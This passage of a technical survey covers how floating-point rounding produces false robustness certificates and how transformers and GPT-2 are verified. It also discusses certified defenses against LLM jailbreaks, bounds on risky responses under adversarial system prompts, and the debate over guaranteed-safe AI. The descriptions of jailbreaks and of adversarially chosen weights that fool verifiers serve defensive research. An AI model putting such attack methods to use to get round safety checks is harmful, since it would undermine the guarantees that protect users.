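where ∇f(x) is the gradient at the input and K is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient itself. The second bound is tighter when ε is less than 2(L − ‖∇f(x)‖)/K. With L = 10, a local gradient of length 2 and K = 40, this means any ε below 0.4. At ε = 0.1 the bounds are 1 and 0.4. Once L and K are known, each new input needs only its output and gradient. This does not work for ReLU networks in general, because their gradients jump when a neuron switches on or off, so no finite K exists.

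## Rounding error: certificates for a network that is not the one deployed

The certificates described so far concern a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds at almost every step. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision, the standard 64-bit format, on a computer that rounds every result toward minus infinity. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ this format contains only even integers, so 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. As a result,

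(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The order in which a deployed network does its arithmetic depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

### Where rounding enters

Rounding can undermine a certificate in three ways. The verifier may round its bound in the wrong direction. An optimization solver may return a solution that only approximately satisfies its constraints. Or the bound may be correct for the real-number network but not for the deployed one, so even a verifier that calculates exactly can give a false certificate.

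Solvers usually accept small violations of their constraints, often up to about a millionth. A violation in the primal problem may produce a false counterexample, which we can detect by running the network on it. A violation in the dual problem is more dangerous because it can make the reported bound tighter than the constraints justify. In the original two-neuron example, the linear program's bound of 3 comes from adding z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 and x₁ ≤ 1. If the solver multiplies the second inequality by 0.999999 instead of 1, it reports a bound of 2.999999, which is too low because it ignores the leftover term 0.000001·x₁. To repair the bound, we add the largest value this term can take on the box. Chiu and Zhang's eigenvalue correction makes the same kind of repair for semidefinite programs.

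### False certificates that researchers have found

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested claims certified by MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that violated the certified claim. A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. Jia and Rinard were looking for claims with almost no margin, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary images. CROWN certified none of the 32 MNIST claims because its relaxation was too loose to prove such small margins. A loose relaxation can therefore happen to leave enough margin to cover rounding errors.

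In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) tested verifiers on unaltered test images. They asked the verifiers to certify distances at which the researchers had already found a misclassified image, so no certificate should have been possible. A mixed-integer verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 such distances on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, and β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 on a much smaller network. All these distances were at the edge of each network's robustness, and Jin and colleagues measured them in rounded arithmetic too. In 2025, Szász and colleagues found that they could mislead every verifier they tested about how a deployed network behaves.

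### Rounding outward

A verifier can keep its own arithmetic sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Jin and colleagues prove that if every step in calculating a certified radius can be done with such intervals, the lower end of the final interval is a valid certified radius. When they applied the method to linear classifiers, their attacks stopped succeeding.

Subtracting a small constant from the radius is simpler but unsound, because the rounding error depends on the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In one extreme example with inputs in the billions, the error reached about 1,000. Jia and Rinard reject the similar shortcut of verifying a network at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999.

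Outward rounding also covers the deployed computation if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and at the same precision. For (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, outward rounding gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results, 0 and 1. For (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 1 and excludes the 0 that the other order produces. Szász and colleagues prove that no such guarantee holds in general when the order is unknown or varies. They suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard.

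### Certifiers with machine-checked proofs

Careful rounding does not make a certifier sound if its code has a bug. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes several flaws in an earlier Lipschitz certifier. To avoid dividing by zero, the certifier added a small constant to the length of a vector, which made the Lipschitz bounds too small for some networks with small weights. For one such network, it certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of Euclidean length 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The certifier's method for computing norms was also unsound in principle, because it approaches the norm of a weight matrix from below and so underestimates it if it stops early.

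The replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a formal specification. It calculates with exact fractions and approaches each norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is never smaller than the norm we want, but for a 128-by-128 matrix it can be 11 times too large. Each step then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm we want. After 12 steps, we take the 4,096th root of the Frobenius norm, which reduces a factor of 11 to about 1.0006.

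The verified certifier certified almost as many MNIST images as the unverified one, 95.74 percent compared with 95.76 percent. But computing with exact fractions is slow, and bounding the norms of a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. The certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

Large verifiers are too complex to verify in this way. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) instead checks the mathematical rules that a certifier uses, for all possible networks, but this does not rule out errors in the code. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) has the verifier write out a proof for a smaller program to check, partly because rounding errors can make verifiers report false proofs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker for one such verifier, Marabou, itself uses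 floating-point numbers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that avoids them but is slower.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) goes further by defining the network, the bounds and a model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, a proof assistant. Of 30 MNIST properties, its Lean checks proved 6, while an external α-CROWN program reported 13 as verified. The 6 successful checks ran on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's proof kernel cannot reason about. *TorchLean* also assumes that a graphics processor follows the formal model.

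### Adding the network's own rounding error to the bound

The Dafny certifier makes no rounding errors, but its specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives inputs for which the certifier's certificates are false on the deployed network. A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the real-number network's constant and bounds the rounding error separately.

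Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the exact margin. Let E(x) bound the rounding error in the margin at the input x, and let E(B) bound it at every input within Euclidean distance ε of x. For any such input x′,

rounded margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E(B)

≥ exact margin at x − Lε − E(B)

≥ rounded margin at x − E(x) − Lε − E(B)

If the last line is positive for every wrong class, the theorem guarantees that the deployed network gives the same answer at every x′ its number format can represent.

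The error bounds come from a standard result about sums. When a computer adds up n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their magnitudes, plus a tiny term for numbers near zero. The constant u is half the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, or 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. The bound holds for every order of addition. For the three-number sum at the start of this section, a similar analysis gives an error bound of about 8, which covers both results.

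Murray carries two quantities through the network. One is r, an upper bound on the length of the vector entering a layer, and the other is D, an upper bound on that vector's accumulated rounding error. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, weights W and no biases,

new r = ‖W‖r

new D = ‖W‖D + κ‖|W|‖(r + D), with κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

again apart from a minute term. The first part of the new D is the old error, stretched by the layer. The second part is the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles. For E(B), the calculation starts with D = 0 and r = ‖x‖ + ε.

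The theorem assumes fully connected layers, rounding to the nearest representable number, and activations such as ReLU that need no rounding. It also requires that no number overflow, which the method checks layer by layer. Some software departs from these assumptions. For example, TensorFlow replaces the 32-bit numbers closest to zero with zero, though Murray shows that slightly larger error terms would cover this. A proof assistant has checked the theory for one fixed order of addition, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

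These worst-case bounds can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, developers can also run the network in double precision and measure how far the two runs differ at x. Adding the small error bound for the double-precision run to this difference gives a tighter E(x), and the same run gives smaller values of r for the surrounding inputs. The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

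| Dataset | ε | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case rounding bound | Bound with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (characters), 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
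| EMNIST (characters), 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because its images have more pixels, which makes the input vectors longer and the rounding bounds larger, while the ε to certify is smaller. The average input length is 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

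The method is also fast. Murray bounds the norms in double precision and tracks the rounding error of that calculation too. The whole calculation takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of many hours, and each input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, accounts for the network's rounding, but it adds an error term for every product, and these terms compound through its analysis. Murray compared the two methods on the five image networks, counting only images that were both certified and correctly classified. When GPUPoly accounted for 32-bit rounding, it kept 99.6 percent of such images on MNIST but only 7.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 percent on the 47-class EMNIST, even with settings that understate its rounding error. Murray's method, using measurements, kept 76.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 98.3 percent on EMNIST.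 GPUPoly's perturbation sets were also smaller, since they were boxes inside Murray's balls.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Switching the network to fixed-point arithmetic can remove the problem. Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a fixed step, so a computer can store them as integers, and integer addition is exact unless it overflows. With 64-bit integers, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1 regardless of the order in which the terms are added.

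Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on ordinary floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, the exact value of any sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the hardware's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum.

The network still has to round its activations to multiples of s₀, but it does so at known points and by a known rule, so the verifier can treat the rounding as part of the network. A relaxation can enclose each rounding operation between two parallel lines, s₀/2 above and s₀/2 below the unrounded value. A certificate for the original real-number network does not carry over, so developers have to verify the rounded network itself. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training and verification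 much less for rounded networks than for real-valued ones.

### When rounding matters

For an ordinary image classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margins. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard overturned was 0.00032. The MNIST images that Raghunathan and colleagues certified with their SDP had an average margin of 4.5 under attack, which is more than 10,000 times larger. This comparison is rough because the networks were different.

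Murray's search for false certificates on three ordinarily trained networks found them only for perturbations of length 0.000002 or less. At the values of ε in the table, it found none for any certified test image. The search was not exhaustive, but it also suggests that most of the 27 points lost on CIFAR-10 come from the difficulty of proving that the errors are small, not from the errors themselves. Measurements alone recover about half of the loss.

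Low precision makes the errors much larger. For a sum of 784 products, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the standard error bound is about 0.005 percent of the sum of their magnitudes in 32-bit arithmetic and 47 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's method lost no certificates at 64 bits and certified nothing at 16 bits. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. This should reduce the error, but the theorem does not yet cover it. Wider layers also increase the error bound because their sums are longer. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss of certificates from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, though using measurements kept the loss to at most 1.4 points.

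Rounding also matters more when the certificate has little slack, which is likely when someone uses a complete verifier to search for the largest radius it will certify.

The risk is greatest when the weights come from an untrusted source. An adversary can choose weights that make rounding errors large while barely changing the network's accuracy or its real-number certificates. On three such networks, Murray found false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 ordinary test images at the standard values of ε. The new method certified nothing on these networks.

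Large networks are harder to protect against rounding error because worst-case error bounds grow from layer to layer. *TAO* (2025), which checks floating-point computations, says it is impractical to carry such bounds through a deep network and instead bounds the error of each operation separately. This can show that each operation stayed within its error bound, but it does not limit how far the errors can move the final output.

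## Transformers and language models: which properties have been certified

Most of the networks discussed so far multiply uncertain values only by fixed weights. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also multiplies uncertain values by each other. This loosens the relaxations, which is one reason even small vision transformers were hard to verify in the 2026 competition. With text, it is also much less clear than with images which changes a certificate should cover.

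### What attention adds

A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector. Attention heads then move information between tokens. To update one token, a head computes a query q from it, and a key k_j and a value v_j from each token j that it can read. All three are linear functions of the token vectors. The head then computes

score_j = q·k_j/√d

weight_j = exp(score_j)/Σ_i exp(score_i)

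output = Σ_j weight_j·v_j

where d is the length of the query. The middle step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If an attacker can change the tokens, the first and last steps both multiply two uncertain quantities.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for this architecture by enclosing each product between linear functions. The standard enclosure is named after McCormick. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then z = xy satisfies

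z ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

z ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

z ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

z ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

Each inequality comes from multiplying two quantities whose signs we know. The first, for example, comes from expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0. Together, the inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the product's graph over the box.

At x = y = 2 the true product is 4. What the inequalities allow there depends on the width of the box:

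| Range of x and of y | Products allowed at x = y = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 3.99 to 4.01 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |

The error at the center is the product of the two half-widths, so doubling both ranges quadruples it. A single attention score in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, adds up 64 such products.

The inequalities also do not account for any link between x and y. For example, when a token attends to itself, x and y can both equal the same number t between −1 and 1. Their product t² is never negative, but at t = 0 the inequalities allow a value of −1. A semidefinite relaxation excludes this by requiring the variable that represents the square to be at least t².

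Shi and colleagues use only the first and third inequalities. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use all four. They write the smaller of two upper bounds U₁ and U₂ as U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂) and relax that ReLU with a linear lower bound of slope α. This gives the upper bound (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1, so gradient steps can improve α, as in α-CROWN.

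The softmax needs its own relaxation. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens whose scores differ by anything from −2 to 2. When the scores are equal, each token's weight is 0.5, but a linear upper bound of the kind used in early transformer verifiers allows a weight of up to 0.91. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derive curved bounds, the tightest of which allows up to 0.67. These bounds can be used in a convex program but not in ordinary backward substitution, which requires linear bounds.

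Bounding each weight separately also ignores the fact that the weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The lower ends sum to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the separate ranges would also allow the second weight to equal the first.

### How hard one head is to verify

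The softmax turns out not to be the main obstacle. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies the largest value that a head's output can take in a chosen direction. Let h_j be the component of token j's value in that direction. The output exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

Σ_j exp(score_j)·(h_j − λ) > 0

If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so we can maximize the terms separately. The exact worst case is the λ at which the largest possible sum is zero.

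This also works for lists of synonyms if we solve a separate problem for each candidate for the query. With 20 words and eight candidates for each, there are about 10¹⁸ sentences but only eight problems to solve. The answer is exact only if the head's input tokens vary independently. They generally don't after the first layer, because each vector then depends on many words.

When the query and a key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. For heads whose score can vary over a range of 1.12 to 2, Ataei also proves that no fast method can always give an upper bound within half a percent of the output's range, unless P = NP.

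Ataei's own relaxation combines a semidefinite matrix of products with a convex constraint for the exponential, which keeps scores and values linked. For example, suppose one token has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −1 and 1, and the other has score 0 and value 0. The first token's weight can reach 0.73 and its value can reach 2, so bounding them separately allows an output of 1.46. The true maximum is 0.57, because the weight peaks at t = 1 and the value peaks at t = −1.

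The error of this relaxation shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the radius. The change in the output shrinks at the same rate, so interval bounds overstate it by a similar factor however small the perturbation is. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei's bounds limit what one head adds to the computation, but not the text the model generates.

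### Certificates for text classifiers

Certification of text models began with word substitutions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses IBP to pass intervals containing every allowed replacement through the network, so one calculation covers every combination of substitutions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) does the same for synonyms and misspelled characters, starting from a simplex with the replacements at its corners. Shallow networks trained for these bounds could be certified well, but the intervals became too loose to use on BERT, a transformer, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022).

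Shi and colleagues certified sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, which they had trained from scratch. The attacker could move one word's vector by a limited distance. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the classification. These are the average Euclidean distances for ten Yelp reviews:

| Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the label |
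|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The certified radius falls from about half to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest such word. On movie reviews, it falls from 69 to 29 percent. Shi and colleagues also simplified the networks' normalization layers to tighten the bounds, and they considered BERT too hard to verify tightly.

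A certificate saves computation when many words can change at once. When only one can change, searching the vocabulary already gives an exact answer for real words. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) certified long sequences in which each word could be swapped for any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Their method uses zonotopes, convex sets that record how values vary together, and its certified radii were on average 28 times larger than the previous best.

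Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. The certificates covered changes to one word's vector. The researchers' blended bounds made little difference in one-layer models, but in six-layer models the certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method.

### Certificates for language models

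Zhang and colleagues certified next-token predictions of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They let every number in every token's vector change by up to ε = 0.002. On 45 of 50 prompts, they proved that the predicted token would stay ahead of the other 19 most likely candidates. They could prove that it would stay ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens on only 20 prompts. They also certified 95 percent of the sentiment classifications of BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. Attacks showed that at most 98 percent could be certified.

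The results for whole models are not quite proofs, although Zhang and colleagues call all these results sound. The method approximates several layers by a linear map and has to bound the approximation error. A rigorous formula for that bound exists, but the reported results use an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests.

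Their results for the first layer do not depend on this estimate. Earlier interpretability research had identified two heads in this layer that attend to the previous copy of a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified that one head's main target stayed the same on all 60 test prompts, but they could certify the other head on only one prompt. The other head might still be stable on more prompts. But in a broader test of this layer, they certified 70.2 percent of cases, and attacks showed that at most 72.7 percent could be stable, so most of the difference between the two heads is probably real.

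The bounds quickly get worse as models become deeper or wider. For the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 percent of attention targets, while attacks showed that at most 90.9 percent could be certified. Each input took about 45 minutes.

Deployed models are far larger. Some open-weight models have 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small, and the leading companies generally do not publish the size of theirs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes formal verification as limited to small networks so far, but predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

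Other methods already provide some guarantees for models of that size. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) protects Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, by removing random parts from many copies of the prompt and combining the model's results on them. Suppose an attacker changes 3 of 100 tokens and each copy keeps 10 tokens at random. About 73 percent of the copies then contain no changed token, so the attack cannot overturn a large enough majority. The certificate covers a limited number of changed tokens, and it applies to the combined system, not to a single run of the model.

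*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to one given prompt passes a chosen check. Its verifier builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. If finished responses with a total probability of 0.6 pass and others with a total of 0.3 fail, the true probability of passing lies between 0.6 and 0.7. This is branch and bound without convex relaxation, since the model supplies the exact probabilities.

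Wadhwa and colleagues applied it to open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a failing response exceeds a set limit. With the same budget, their verifier proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on sampling. They also wrapped requests in randomly drawn adversarial system prompts. For every model and task, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of prompts built this way were risky.

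### What the perturbation sets contain

A ball around a word's vector is convenient for a relaxation, but most of its points match no text, and it may contain no text other than the original. The values of ε that Zhang and colleagues used for whole models are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest token swap. For someone who can only type text, the certificate therefore covers only the original input. It can still be informative about how stable the model's internal computation is, or about an attacker who can alter the vectors directly.

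A larger ball causes the opposite problem. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. A ball around "good" that is large enough to contain its synonyms may also contain "bad", in which case a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong for some inputs in it.

Lists of synonyms avoid both problems, but the guarantee then depends on which synonyms the list's author chose. Neither approach covers most rewording. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that balls around embeddings capture only substitutions, not insertions, deletions or swaps. Inserting one word near the start shifts every later word, which can change almost all of the input vectors.

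Zhang and colleagues also tried sets that each contain five paraphrases of a sentence and every mixture of them. These sets are up to 3,500 times as wide as the team's usual perturbation set. In BERT-tiny's first layer, they certified 43 to 57 percent of one head's attention targets on these sets and 0 to 57 percent of the other's. The five paraphrases had to have the same number of tokens, and a sixth paraphrase may lie outside the set.

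Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. A guarantee that holds only for a limited number of changed tokens leaves out many of them, because an attacker can write an entirely new prompt instead of editing an existing one.

### What a language model should be proved to do

A classifier's margin has a simple formula, but nobody has a comparable one for "harmless" or "honest". Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are relative to the checker the user picks, which can be a text search, a program that analyzes code, or another language model. If a toxicity classifier misses a veiled threat, the proof treats the response containing it as safe.

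Honesty is even harder to specify in this way, because whether a statement is a lie depends partly on what the speaker believes, and their checker reads only the response. Even with access to every fact, it could identify false statements but not distinguish lies from mistakes.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues center a research program on this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or something weaker, such as an asymptotic guarantee.

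Suppose a neural network controls the outflow of a water tank, at most 2 units of water flow in per minute, and the level must never exceed 10. The inflow limit is part of the world model, and the maximum level is the specification. It is enough for the verifier to prove that the network releases at least 2 units per minute whenever the level is between 8 and 10. A convex relaxation can supply this kind of lower bound on a network's output over an interval. But if a storm brings in 3 units per minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no error.

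In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues for a stronger guarantee. He says that people facing a superintelligent adversary need systems that cannot cause harm under the laws of physics, which no AI can violate, however intelligent it is. He also predicts that AI will transform formal verification.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather researchers listed specific threats and dealt with them directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He is extremely skeptical that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

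The proposal contains a partial answer to Hatfield-Dodds. The world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and where possible it should include too many outcomes rather than too few. In the tank example, the designers could assume an inflow of up to 5 units. I think this works for narrow systems with measurable limits. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, a model broad enough to include every real outcome would probably also include disasters that the verifier could not rule out.

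*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, replies to both critics. One commenter on the reply called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible or that anyone will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. Another thought most of the plan was too immature to help if advanced AI arrives soon, but defended using AI to make software more secure. Software suits the plan better because its behavior follows from its code, so the world model can be much smaller.

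Later work has focused on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It cites earlier research in which the error of such a simplification could be measured. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

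A world model that deliberately includes too many outcomes resembles a convex relaxation, but it is harder to justify. We can prove that a relaxation contains everything a neural network does because we know the network's weights. Nobody has the equations for the world, so the claim that a world model includes every relevant outcome has to rest on observation and expert judgment.

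## Finding sparse codes with a known dictionary

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next, as well as its responses. When they use convex relaxation, they need the solution to a hard problem, not just a bound on its value, so a relaxation helps only if it has the same solution as the original problem.

### More features than dimensions

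Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the usual model. Each feature, such as "is written in French", has its own direction, and an activation h is a weighted sum of these directions:

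h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

The directions are called atoms. Together they form the dictionary D, and the list of weights x is the code. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular atoms, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap does little harm as long as the code is sparse, meaning that nearly all its weights are zero. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state the hypothesis as three conditions: atoms far outnumber dimensions, no two atoms are closely aligned, and only a few weights are nonzero.

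If the hypothesis holds, the code for an activation shows which features are present. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers have reported features related to deception and dangerous content. In practice they also have to learn the dictionary, but finding the code is hard even when the dictionary is known.

### From counting weights to adding them up

With more atoms than dimensions, many codes produce the same activation. For example, three atoms of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three weights doesn't change the activation. An activation equal to the first atom, d₁, therefore has the code (1 + t, t, t) for every t, and we want the sparsest of these, (1, 0, 0).

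Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. There are about 10¹¹² ways to choose 30 atoms out of 65,536. The standard relaxation, basis pursuit, replaces the number of nonzero weights with the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ1 norm:

minimize |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| subject to Dx = h

Minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values is a convex problem, and splitting each weight into a positive and a negative part turns it into a linear program. If no weight exceeds 1 in magnitude, this sum is never larger than the number of nonzero weights, so its minimum is a lower bound on the smallest possible number of nonzero weights.

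For the activation d₁, the sum of absolute weights is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, and this gives the right code. Minimizing the sum of squares would also be a convex problem, but its solution is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has no zeros. Squaring a small weight makes it much smaller, so the sum of squares is lowest when the weight is spread over many atoms.

Minimizing the ℓ1 norm can also return the wrong code. Suppose the true code is (1, 1, 0), whose ℓ1 norm is 2. Since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, the code (0, 0, −1) gives the same activation with an ℓ1 norm of 1. Even an exhaustive search for the sparsest code would return the wrong one here. In more dimensions, basis pursuit can miss the sparsest code even when it is unique. If two perpendicular atoms produced h, but three others point almost exactly along h, a combination of those three can produce h with a smaller ℓ1 norm.

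### A guarantee from coherence

The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary measures how closely its two most similar atoms are aligned. For atoms of length 1, it is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) gives the standard guarantee. If h = Dx exactly and x has fewer than

(1 + 1/μ)/2

nonzero weights, then x is both the sparsest code for h and the only solution of the ℓ1 problem.

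The proof is short. Suppose x + v is another code for h, so that Dv = 0, and let V be the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Taking the dot product of Dv with the atom dᵢ gives

vᵢ = −(sum over j ≠ i of (dᵢ·dⱼ)vⱼ)

The right-hand side is at most μ(V − |vᵢ|) in magnitude, so |vᵢ| is at most μV/(1 + μ). If x has k nonzero weights, the magnitudes of v's entries at those positions add up to at most kμV/(1 + μ), which is less than V/2 when k is below the limit. Moving from x to x + v can lower the ℓ1 norm only at those positions. It raises the norm by |vᵢ| at every other position, which adds up to more than V/2, so the norm increases overall.

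For the three atoms in the plane, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem covers codes with one nonzero weight. No arrangement of three atoms in a plane has a lower coherence. In general, n atoms in d dimensions have a coherence of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), the Welch bound. With 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0151 and the limit is at most 33.55, so the theorem covers codes with at most 33 nonzero weights.

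Real dictionaries fall well short of this. If we drew the 65,536 atoms at random, the worst of their two billion pairs would probably have a dot product of about 0.1, and the guarantee would cover at most 5 nonzero weights. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that learned dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because most of the networks that learn them cannot produce negative weights. Even one such pair brings the coherence close to 1, so the theorem covers at most one nonzero weight, however well separated the other atoms are. This is one reason *DB-KSVD* (2025) calls coherence a "blunt instrument".

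### Random dictionaries allow many more nonzero weights

The coherence guarantee covers codes whose number of nonzero weights grows only with the square root of the dimension. *Analysis of Basis Pursuit Via Capacity Sets* (2010) reports that in practice basis pursuit usually recovers codes whose number of nonzero weights is proportional to the dimension.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, explains this with the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property for s nonzero weights if it roughly preserves the length of every code that sparse:

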